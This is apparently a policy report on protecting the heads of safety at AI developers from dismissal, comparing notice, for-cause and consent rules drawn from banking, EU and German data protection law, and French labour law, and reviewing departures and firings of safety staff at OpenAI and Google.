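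The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, had known about Moore's allegations for years. HBOS had commissioned its own auditor, KPMG, to investigate them. KPMG's report did not support Moore, and the FSA accepted it. Crosby joined the FSA's board in 2004 and became its deputy chairman in 2007. He denied the allegations but resigned the day after Moore's evidence became public.

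There is no proof that Crosby's seat affected how the FSA handled the matter. But the arrangement was poor even without him, because HBOS chose and paid KPMG, which was already its auditor. KPMG may have been right about why HBOS dismissed Moore, but the FSA had no independent way of knowing, and a bank's own auditor would find it awkward to contradict the chief executive on such a question.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined the bank's failure in an April 2013 report, *An accident waiting to happen*. It described the risk function as a serious weakness. Successive heads of risk had too little experience in risk management and too little standing relative to the lending divisions, and they expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. The commission also criticized the FSA for concentrating on the wrong things.

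Keeping Moore would probably not have saved HBOS. Most of the losses came from corporate lending, overseas business and the treasury department, while his warnings were largely about selling to ordinary customers. The stronger argument for notice is that an examiner who spent a few weeks on how the bank treated its risk staff in 2005 could have learned that risk officers had little power anywhere in the bank, including in the divisions that later caused its failure.

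The commission's work led to Britain's present regime for senior managers, whose notice rules took effect in March 2016. Parliament had also let regulators choose and hire an outside investigator at the firm's expense. Any body that received notices about AI safety heads would need that power, or at least a veto over the company's choice, like the one the FTC has over Meta's privacy assessor. Letting the company hire its own law firm to review the dismissal would repeat the FSA's mistake.

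### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022. The previous one gave up the role in April and left the company in October, and the bank did not have a successor until around the end of the year. No one has shown that this was a retaliatory dismissal. While the post was empty, interest rates rose quickly, and the long-dated bonds the bank had bought with customers' deposits lost value. The bank failed in March 2023 after a run.

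Federal rules required a bank of this size to have a chief risk officer, and the bank's supervisors at the Federal Reserve knew it did not have one. In 2022 they formally criticized the board's oversight, the risk management program and the internal audit, and that summer they downgraded the bank's rating for governance and controls.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review in April 2023. He concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it quickly fix the problems they did identify. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Barr also blamed weaker rules for midsized banks since 2018 and a supervisory culture that had become less assertive.

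A notice about the departing risk chief would have added almost nothing here, since the supervisors already had the information. They lacked an automatic next step. For example, if a rule had barred a bank from growing its balance sheet after 90 days without a permanent risk officer, no official would have had to make an unpopular decision. The equivalent for an AI company would be a bar on new frontier releases while nobody with the required authority holds the safety post.

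The vacancy in Silicon Valley Bank's risk chief post was probably more a symptom of the bank's problems than a cause. The bank's interest rate risk had built up before April 2022, while it had a risk chief, and the supervisors' criticisms covered that period too. A regulator who took the filled post as a sign that all was well in 2021 would have been wrong.

The HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank cases can't show how often notice works, because nobody writes a report when a supervisor calls a bank about a risk officer's exit and the bank changes its mind. They do show that notice can fail even when the supervisors are experienced, well staffed and have far more power over the firm than anyone has over an AI developer.

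A chief executive weighing a dismissal has to consider how likely the regulator is to act and how long it could delay a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dismissing the safety head would bring a release forward by one month, but an investigation would push it three months past its original date. On average, the dismissal speeds up the release unless the chance of an investigation is above one in four. If an investigation would push the release back only two weeks, the chance has to be above two in three. A regulator that seldom acts can therefore still deter dismissals if it can delay a release for a long time, but it will deter very little if it can only ask questions.

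### Who could receive notice about an AI safety head

No AI developer has a supervisor like a bank's, but several public offices already receive safety information from these companies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the research nonprofit METR, lists what California and the EU require. The list covers incidents, risk assessments and whistleblower reports, but doesn't include notice that a company has dismissed its head of safety.

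| Possible recipient | What it already receives | What it could do with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from companies' internal use of models | Compare the notice with recent reports and alert the attorney general |
| California's attorney general | Reports from whistleblowers, and the promises OpenAI made in 2025 | Question the company, and sue if it has broken SB 53 or its own framework |
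| New York's oversight office | Incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Ask questions and mention departures in its public reports |
| EU AI Office | Reports of serious incidents, within two to 15 days depending on the harm | Demand documents, evaluate the model, require changes and propose fines |

The Office of Emergency Services is the natural recipient of a notice, because the companies already send it their risk summaries, by default every three months. If the summaries named the safety head, a change of name from one to the next would be informative to a reader who knew the reason for it. But the office mainly responds to fires and earthquakes, and SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to do anything, so it would need to pass the notice to someone who could act on it.

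California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own published framework, and Kodama and Chen note that the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A dismissal would therefore matter legally if it left the company unable to follow the framework, for instance because nobody held a post that the framework relies on. The penalty is tiny relative to the money involved in a frontier release, but a lawsuit would also bring publicity and force the company to hand over documents. The attorney general has additional influence over OpenAI through the 2025 memorandum, whose notice clauses don't cover dismissals but which gives the office regular access to senior people. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, could ask for a copy of any notice, because both the company and its nonprofit parent are Delaware corporations. Neither attorney general has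 equivalent power over Anthropic, which has no controlling charity.

Under SB 53, a developer also may not use a contract to stop staff who manage catastrophic risk from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger or a breach of the law. A safety head's severance agreement therefore can't stop them from reporting either. It might still cover a lesser concern, such as a view that the company had tested a model too hastily. The British rule is broader because it overrides exit agreements for everything the firm has to report.

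New York's RAISE Act puts its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The department is probably more used than the other regulators to asking a company why an executive left. The act doesn't require notice of a dismissal, but the office could require it without a new law if its power to write rules is broad enough. Kodama and Chen describe the statute as otherwise quite similar to California's, so a company could send the same notice to both states.

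The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Office also has the best legal basis for taking an interest in a dismissal. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to keeping risk staff independent, giving them incentives to estimate risk correctly, and not retaliating against people who take concerns to the authorities. The dismissal of a safety head would be evidence of whether a company is keeping these commitments. Meta has not signed the code, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission's guidelines say that such companies may get more requests for information, so the AI Office could ask Meta to give notice of a dismissal.

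The main difficulty is the office's distance from the people involved. Most American safety heads work in California under contracts to which European whistleblower law doesn't apply, and an official in Brussels who wants to hear their side can do so only if they are willing to talk. Nothing public suggests that the Irish company OpenAI makes responsible under the code employs the people who run safety.

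Sending the notice to two offices at once, probably the California attorney general and the AI Office, would make up for some of these weaknesses. Each office could see whether the other had asked any questions, and a company could not rely on one friendly official. The notice would need only a few pages. It should give the date of the dismissal, say who made the decision, list the releases the safety head was working on and any objections still open, and name the person taking over. It should also include the safety head's private contact details, so that the regulator can talk to someone other than the company.

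Companies could fairly object that most executives leave for ordinary reasons, and that an official inquiry each time would embarrass people who had merely been bad at the job. Requiring reasons would also bring lawyers into every conversation about a safety head's performance. Both problems would be smaller if the notice were confidential and the recipient had to treat it as a reason to ask questions, not as an accusation. But confidentiality would make the regulator's response harder to scrutinize. At HBOS, nobody outside could see that the FSA had accepted the bank's own review. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing each year how many notices it received and in how many cases it interviewed the person who had left.

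### What investors would learn

A listed company also has to tell its shareholders when certain officers retire, resign or lose their jobs, by filing a Form 8-K under Item 5.02 within four business days. These officers are the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and the "named executive officers", who are mainly the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers in the company's latest pay disclosure.

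A safety head can get on this list only by being paid enough, which is possible in an industry that gives researchers very large share awards. The person must also be an executive officer, which generally means running a main part of the business or making policy for the whole company. At OpenAI, Glaese, who runs research as well as safety, might qualify if the company were publicly traded, but an interim head of safety systems one level down almost certainly would not. At Alphabet, the head of safety at one subsidiary is very unlikely to be among the five people whose pay the parent company reports.

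The same rules apply to Anthropic once its shares are listed. If its Responsible Scaling Officer is not a named executive officer, the company could replace that person without any filing, and outsiders would learn of the change from a news report or the name on the next Risk Report. Anthropic might have to disclose more if it had told investors that it depended on that particular person, but a company can easily avoid saying that.

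Where Item 5.02 does apply to an officer, the company must disclose the departure and its date but not the reason. The rule for directors is much stronger. When a director resigns because of a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement, give the director a copy of the description and publish any letter the director sends in reply. This rule would cover a member of an AI company's safety committee who resigned over a release, if the committee belonged to the listed company's own board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so even after a stock market listing, a resignation from it would not trigger a filing unless the member also sat on the company's board.

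A company could close most of this gap without waiting for the SEC, because it can file a Form 8-K voluntarily. It could promise in its safety framework, which California can enforce, to report any change in its head of safety within four business days and to attach the departing person's letter.

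## Dismissal only for cause or with an outside body's consent

A rule that allows dismissal only for cause, or only with an outside body's consent, can stop a dismissal, while a notice rule cannot. A court enforces a for-cause rule after the dismissal, whereas the outside body decides before it.

Europe uses both protections for data protection officers, who check that an organization handles personal data lawfully. Public bodies and many companies must have one. The job resembles a safety head's because the officer works for the organization and sometimes has to tell it that something it wants to launch breaks the rules.

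### The GDPR and Germany's stricter rule

Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids an organization from dismissing or penalizing its data protection officer "for performing his tasks". This is weaker than a for-cause rule because it prohibits only one reason for dismissal. A company can still remove the officer to save money, and an officer who thinks that isn't the real reason has to persuade a court.

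A rule against dismissing safety heads for doing their job would fill the gap that California's SB 53 leaves for those who have reported nothing. It would bar a developer from dismissing a safety head for writing an unwelcome risk assessment, since writing risk assessments is part of the job.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act is stricter. It lets a company remove the officer only for just cause, which the civil code defines as facts so serious that the employer can't reasonably be expected to keep the person even until a notice period ends. Stealing from the company would normally qualify, but a run of mediocre work normally would not. The company also needs just cause to end the officer's employment, both during the appointment and for a year after it. The extra year prevents a company from replacing the officer and then dismissing them without just cause a week later.

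The civil code also gives the employer only two weeks to dismiss the officer after learning the facts, so an executive can't wait and use an officer's old mistake as grounds for dismissal when the officer objects to something.

The German protection covers only officers the law requires a company to appoint. SB 53 doesn't require an AI developer to have a safety head, so a company copying the German rule would also have to promise to keep the post, as Anthropic does for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

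### Leistritz and X-FAB

In February 2018 a German company, Leistritz, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer. In July it gave her notice, saying that it was reorganizing and would outsource both jobs. She had worked there for just under six months, a period in which ordinary German employees have little protection against dismissal. Two courts still ruled the dismissal invalid, because a data protection officer can be dismissed only for just cause and a reorganization doesn't qualify.

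Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a country could protect officers against dismissals unrelated to data protection. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU ruled that it could. The GDPR protects the officer's independence, and member states may add stricter employment rules, provided a company can still dismiss an officer who no longer has the professional qualities for the job or who doesn't do it as the GDPR requires.

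A company can easily cite a reorganization as its reason for removing a safety head, because it doesn't have to criticize the person's work. Under the German rule, it would have to show that the person had done something seriously wrong.

The CJEU's limit mattered in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). X-FAB, a chipmaker, had appointed the chair of its works council, which represents the staff, as its data protection officer. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, Thuringia's data protection authority objected that the two roles conflicted. X-FAB removed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the authority's request. He sued, and two courts ruled that he still held the post.

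The CJEU held that a national rule would undermine the GDPR if it kept a data protection officer in post despite a conflict of interest. A conflict can arise when the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. In *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), the Federal Labour Court ruled that X-FAB had been entitled to remove its data protection officer, who also chaired the works council. The works council decides how it uses personal data, and the chair represents the council, so he could not reliably check that use. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could do the job, according to its press release (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023).

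The regulator had asked for the removal and the company had agreed, but it still took five and a half years to establish that the removal was lawful. A dispute that long at an AI company could leave two people claiming to be its safety head while it released many models.

If the CJEU's test for conflicts of interest were applied to OpenAI, it would raise the same doubt as the Basel principles about Mia Glaese's combined post there.

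### Germany's industrial safety officers

German industrial safety law offers a closer parallel to AI than privacy law does. Operators of plants where a major accident could happen must appoint a hazardous-incident officer, who advises on preventing accidents and reports faults that could cause one. Companies that work with radiation need a radiation protection officer. An employer may not disadvantage either officer for doing the job. It may dismiss them only for just cause, both during the appointment and for a year after it ends.

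These laws protect the officer's employment better than the post. They don't require just cause for withdrawing the appointment, so an employer can move an officer to other work for a reason unrelated to how they did the job. A chief executive could use such a reason to remove a safety head before a release. The data protection rule also protects the post, and AI companies should do the same. The employment contract should also state what job the person returns to after leaving the post. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Dismissal of a company data protection officer* (2024), the contract determines whether removing the officer also requires ending part of the employment.

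The procedure for disagreements is also worth copying. If a company rejects a radiation protection officer's proposal for fixing a defect, it must explain why in writing and send copies to the works council and the regulator. If an AI company did the same for each rejected safety recommendation, the records would exist before anyone proposed a dismissal. A court could use these records to judge whether the stated cause was the real one.

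### Consent at the EU's own institutions

The EU gives data protection officers at its own institutions more protection than those at companies. Under Article 44(8) of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), an institution appoints its officer for three to five years and can reappoint them. It can dismiss the officer early only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job, and only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the institutions' use of personal data.

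Some institutions also limit total time in office. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1727* sets four-year terms, up to a total of eight years, for the data protection officer at Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. The European Central Bank allows its officer ten years. A limit ensures that a poor appointee eventually leaves without anyone having to prove grounds for dismissal.

The EDPS never accepts a reorganization, the abolition of the post or a clash with managers' preferences as grounds for dismissing a data protection officer, according to its guidance, *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025). If the officer has a conflict of interest, the institution must show that only dismissal would resolve it. But the EDPS will not oppose a dismissal on grounds unrelated to data protection, such as a failure in the person's other duties.

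This exception matters because most of these officers have other duties. Only 19 of the 69 who answered a 2023 EDPS survey did the job full-time. A manager who wanted to remove a part-time officer could look for grounds in their other duties. The EDPS can examine the officer's appraisals, but it knows much less about those duties than about data protection. A safety head who also ran a research group would be vulnerable in the same way.

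### What happened when an agency didn't wait

In 2025 the European Defence Agency wanted to dismiss its data protection officer before his term ended. It asked the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) for consent, and the EDPS asked for more information. The agency missed the deadline for replying, dismissed him anyway and appointed a successor for four years. The officer told the EDPS, and the agency admitted the breach the same day and apologized.

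In *Decision 55/2025* (2025), the EDPS only reprimanded the agency and didn't order it to take the officer back. The agency said that it had no experience with the procedure and had not meant to undermine the supervisor. That may be true, but a consent rule is little stronger than a notice rule if an agency that breaks it receives only a reprimand.

In July 2025, the EDPS had ruled on another dismissal, at the EU's Committee of the Regions. Its guidance cites both cases as examples of what can happen when an institution fails to obtain consent.

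It has since made the procedure stricter. PPC Land's *EU watchdog tightens grip on data privacy officers with dismissal veto power* (2026) describes rules that took effect in February 2026:

- An institution that asks for consent must promise to leave the officer's duties, access and resources unchanged until the EDPS decides.
- The officer can respond before the EDPS decides.
- The EDPS normally decides within six weeks, but can extend this twice by eight weeks each time.
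- If an institution dismisses the officer without consent, the EDPS orders it to annul the dismissal and apply properly. Ignoring the order can lead to a fine of up to €25,000 per infringement.

The order to annul is the most important change, because appointing a successor in the meantime would no longer make the dismissal final. The fine is small even for a public agency and would be negligible for an AI company. The longest review would take 22 weeks, which is tolerable for a privacy officer, but an AI company would object, with some justification, that this is longer than the gap between many of its releases.

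A consent rule also relies on the independence of whoever gives consent. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU jointly appoint the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees both of them, so a supervisor hoping for another term has a reason not to annoy them. Wojciech Wiewiórowski's five-year term as supervisor ended in December 2024 without a successor, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Ombudsman opens inquiry into Commission's silence on EU privacy chief*. The selection was still unfinished in January 2026.

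### How often consent matters

There appear to be no published figures on how often institutions ask for consent or how often the EDPS refuses it. Two breaches in a year among roughly 70 institutions seem like a lot, since few would want to dismiss an officer early in any given year. But the public record leaves out institutions that dropped a dismissal after an informal call and those that had good grounds for one. The new rules require the EDPS to report each year on how the rules are working, which should eventually provide a count.

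In 2023 the EDPS and 26 other European authorities surveyed data protection officers and the organizations that employ them. Most officers who answered said they received no instructions on how to do their job, but the authorities also found some who lacked independence or couldn't report directly to top management.

These answers can't show whether protection against dismissal helps. The officers were answering a regulator, and the survey didn't include those who had already lost the post. Almost all respondents had at least the basic GDPR protection, so there was no unprotected group for comparison. Comparing German officers with those in countries that apply only the GDPR's minimum would be more informative.

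### French occupational physicians

In France, a private company can dismiss an occupational physician only if the labor inspector, a government official, authorizes it. These physicians examine workers and can declare them unfit for a job, which may require the employer to change the work or find the worker another post.

The inspector first gets the opinion of a medical inspector, a doctor who works for the labor authorities, so the inspector doesn't have to know medicine to judge a claim that the physician is incompetent. An American regulator deciding on a safety head's dismissal could similarly ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for technical advice.

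The French rule also covers some departures other than dismissal. The inspector must authorize a termination that the employer and physician agree on. When a fixed-term contract runs out, the inspector must confirm that its ending is unrelated to the physician's work. This check closes the gap that the US Postal Service's rules leave at the end of its inspector general's term.

### What a breach costs

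In Germany a dismissal without just cause is void, so the employment continues. The company owes the officer's pay for the whole dispute and can't lawfully treat the post as vacant. In the United States the officer usually gets damages instead, as when a company breaches a fixed-term contract.

| Protection | Who decides before the dismissal | Usual result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| German data protection officer | The company | The dismissal is void |
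| EU institution's data protection officer | The EDPS | Order to annul the dismissal |
| French occupational physician | The labor inspector | The dismissal is void and the physician can return |
| US executive with a for-cause contract | The company | Damages |

Damages can matter little to a large developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year dismisses a safety head who has two years left on a contract that pays $2 million a year. The developer would owe at most $4 million in lost salary, which is less than two hours of its revenue.

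The company would probably owe less, because American courts subtract what the person earns elsewhere or could reasonably have earned. If the safety head found a job at $1.5 million after three months, the loss would be about $1.4 million. Safety heads who could easily find well-paid work would therefore receive the least.

If the same person would also have received $30 million in shares over the two years, the company could owe up to $34 million, or about 15 hours of revenue. That is still cheap if the dismissal brings a major release forward by a week. The contract also cannot set a deterrent sum, such as $1 billion, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the loss.

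Fines can be much larger. A company that breaks Article 38 of the GDPR risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, the limit is $400 million. But PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of European data protection cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. If that rate applied here and every fine were the maximum, the expected cost would be about $5 million, little more than the lost salary.

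American law can sometimes treat a dismissal as invalid. If a safety head is an officer of a Delaware corporation, the state's Court of Chancery can decide whether the removal was valid and who holds the office. The court could apply a for-cause rule in the charter or bylaws, whereas breaching one in an employment contract would probably lead only to damages. The charter or bylaw rule would last only until someone with the power to repeal it did so. It should also state that a removal in breach has no effect, though a similar argument did not get the inspectors general reinstated.

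Delaware law also lets a company agree with a stockholder not to take certain actions without someone's approval. Such an agreement could give OpenAI's nonprofit a veto over the dismissal of a safety head, which would come fairly close to a consent rule without new legislation.

### When the protected person is the problem

The German standard makes it hard to remove an incompetent officer, since poor judgment seldom amounts to just cause. The EU institutions' rule is better because it allows dismissal when an officer no longer meets the conditions for the job. A for-cause rule at an AI company should likewise include lost competence as a ground.

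To judge competence, a board committee could ask outside specialists to review a sample of the safety head's past assessments, not just the one that started the dispute. The company would have cause for dismissal if the safety head had missed several capabilities that later tests found, but not if the specialists found only the usual share of mistakes.

A compromised safety head, such as one who has leaked model weights or secretly works with a competitor, is easier to dismiss because any sensible list of grounds for dismissal would include such misconduct. Removal also doesn't have to depend entirely on the employer. German authorities, for example, can require a plant operator to replace a hazardous-incident officer who lacks the necessary expertise or reliability.

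The hardest case is a safety head who is competent and honest but wrong about a particular model. None of these rules treats that as a ground for dismissal. If one did, a chief executive could dismiss the safety head over any disagreement by insisting that they were mistaken. The company needs a way to overrule the safety head's decision without removing them.

Data protection officers advise, but the organization remains responsible for the decision and can reject their advice without dismissing them. Protecting them from dismissal therefore carries fairly little risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, by contrast, must approve certain decisions and could block a release by mistake. If the officer were also very hard to dismiss, one person's error could stop the company for months. The more a safety head can block, the more the company needs someone else, preferably independent directors,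 who can overrule them on the record.

### Shared responsibility and suspension

A body that must consent to a dismissal takes on more responsibility for it than one that is only notified. The company will say it tried to replace the safety head if the body refuses and the head later misses a danger, and the public will ask why the body consented if an accident follows the dismissal. Under French law, the state can be liable for losses caused by unlawfully authorizing a dismissal. An official who fears blame either way may delay the decision, which usually helps the safety head only if they keep their duties in the meantime.

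The outside body would have less responsibility if it only assessed whether the company is punishing the safety head for their work and whether the evidence supports the stated grounds, without judging whether the model was safe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly says that its consent isn't meant to interfere with how institutions organize themselves.

A consent rule can also change how colleagues see the protected person. The EDPS warns against seeing data protection officers as its agents. If engineers thought the safety head answered to a regulator, they might share less with that person, which would make the job harder.

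As with advance notice, this protection needs an exception for urgent cases, because a safety head who may be stealing model weights can't keep access to them for 22 weeks. In France the employer can suspend a physician immediately for gross misconduct, but the suspension is canceled retroactively if the inspector refuses the dismissal.

An AI company could abuse the power to suspend its head of safety, because reversing the suspension later would not undo a release made in the meantime. A rule could allow suspension only on full pay and only for suspected theft, sabotage or similar misconduct, and require the outside body to confirm it within a few days.

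The deputy matters most while the safety head is suspended. Under the EDPS guidance, whoever takes over from an EU institution's data protection officer should have the same guarantees of independence. An AI company could have its safety head name a deputy at the start of the term, with the board's approval, and give the deputy the same protection and powers during a suspension. A chief executive who suspended the safety head to get a release through would then have to deal with a deputy the safety head had chosen.

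## What a hostile chief executive can still do

A chief executive can end a safety head's influence without dismissing them, by taking away the duties, staff, access or reporting line that made the post matter. This is called constructive removal, and the person may be left in post or pressed to resign. Most protections in other fields apply only when someone formally leaves the post, so a chief executive bound by one has a reason to try constructive removal instead.

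OpenAI has the longest public record of changes in safety leadership, but that record is easy to misread. Researchers in this field often leave good jobs, and OpenAI appears never to have announced the dismissal of a safety team's leader.

### Changes in OpenAI's safety leadership

In 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never got what OpenAI had promised, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the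 company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

Leike's own account suggests that a shortage of computing power helped push him out. Nobody has shown that OpenAI withheld it to make him leave, and most research teams at AI companies want more than they get. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman six months earlier, but he expressed confidence in the company when he left.

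In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks, to research on reasoning, without announcing the change publicly. The Information reported that leadership told staff he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. One former senior employee, speaking to Obsolete, thought Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with any real power. OpenAI may have been sincere in describing his new role as bigger.

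Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post after about eight months. In April 2025 he announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team, which he presented as a return to hands-on work. An OpenAI spokesperson said that he had been closely involved in the new *Preparedness Framework* and was excited about other areas. No public evidence contradicts either account. But OpenAI then spread the preparedness work across several teams and only later hired Scandinaro to head it, so his departure weakened the post even though it was voluntary.

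In February 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team after 16 months and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. The company described this as a routine reorganization. Achiam told colleagues in July that he was leaving.

Johannes Heidecke's departure became public the same week. Zeff reported in Wired that it followed the reorganization that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Chen explained in a memo to staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen gave no reason for Heidecke's exit in the memo or the public statement. Heidecke may have objected to the new reporting line, wanted Glaese's job, or had enough after two years. The reorganization came days before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the attack.

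People were also leaving other parts of OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy among that summer's departures. One of its sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, though it is unclear whether the source meant the safety staff too. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July.

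Whatever the reasons, Mądry, Candela and Heidecke all left their posts within about two years. If each had held a published three-year term, OpenAI would have had to explain three early exits. A rule that only the board can remove someone from the post would clearly have covered Mądry's move, but it might not have covered the other two.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. None of them ran a safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

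The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a later Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model, which a news site had described on September 1. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

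The three say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company cited how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says it told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says the only reason it gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and did not act when she asked to have it removed, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

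OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described but does not explain what it was. It also said that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

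The researchers infer that these reasons were pretexts, and some of the evidence fits. They had spent months arguing that OpenAI should keep its models' reasoning visible to human monitors, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access. Other evidence fits OpenAI's account. There was a leak, and disappearing messages make it hard for anyone to check what the researchers sent. One would also expect three different reasons if three people had done different things. The company's denial is weak evidence either way because, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives to deny it.

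Protecting only the safety head would not have helped these three. Korbak says that "OpenAI's head of safety" was in the meeting where he lost his job (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It is not public who made the decision. But a chief executive could use a compliant safety head to remove subordinates who object, and protecting that safety head would then make matters worse.

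In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the company used a pretext after he took security concerns to the board, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal.

Members of Congress have asked OpenAI about such cases but have been able to do little more. Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman in 2024 about whistleblower protections. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on new models until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

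### Cases at other developers

Few comparable cases at other AI developers are public. The closest is at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team on the ethics of AI. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions and said she would work out a leaving date if Google did not meet them. In early December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She says it fired her. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

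The dispute over Gebru's exit matters for the wording of any notice rule. If a rule covered only dismissals, a company could tell the regulator that nobody had been dismissed, and whether the rule applied would depend on the company's own description of the exit. The British form for bank managers avoids this problem because it covers every permanent departure.

Platform companies have also weakened whole teams. In 2024, Sherwood News described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives hired people to build safeguards, lost interest, gradually cut the team's funding, and reorganized it out of existence when its members complained in public. This is one commentator's generalization, and it covers harms from social media as well as AI.

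### November 2023 and the strength of a board vote

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Investors could not block the decision because they had no votes on the board. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Three of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever, lost their seats, while Adam D'Angelo kept his.

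Before the crisis, Altman had criticized Toner for co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, and press reports at the time said senior people had discussed removing her from the board. If a chief executive can get a director removed over a paper like that, the director's vote gives a head of safety little protection.

The directors also had trouble getting information. Toner later said that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes and had not told it about ChatGPT's launch (Fortune, 2024). The independent review found that safety concerns did not cause his removal, but this doesn't contradict her, since directors can have poor information about safety and dismiss a chief executive for broader reasons.

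The OpenAI board's public statement gave staff no example of what Altman had done, and most of them sided with him. A board that refused to let a chief executive dismiss a safety head would also have difficulty explaining its decision to staff. Much of the evidence might be too sensitive to publish, while the chief executive could tell staff that directors who didn't understand the technology were delaying the product and lowering the value of employees' shares.

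Altman kept some influence over oversight after his return, though less than before. He was a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when it was set up in May 2024. He left that September, and OpenAI declined to tell Obsolete why. The committee is now better protected because it belongs to the nonprofit. But Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that, apart from the committee's chair, the nonprofit and company boards overlapped almost completely, and that two new directors ran companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer's chief executive may still judge a safety head independently, but has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

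### Which tactics each protection catches

The table uses a simple version of each protection. Each rule covers the removal of a permanent safety head but not changes to the post. The fixed term is three years, and the board can end it early only in exceptional circumstances. The notice rule requires 30 days' warning and specific reasons. "Stops" means the chief executive can't lawfully do it, "slows" means the chief executive must spend time or money, or explain the decision, to do it, and "misses" means the rule doesn't apply.

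| Tactic | Board vote | Fixed term | Notice | For cause | Consent | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing the post in a reorganization | Slows | Slows | Slows | Stops | Stops | Directors may accept a business reason, but it isn't cause |
| Moving the reporting line | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | The person keeps the post |
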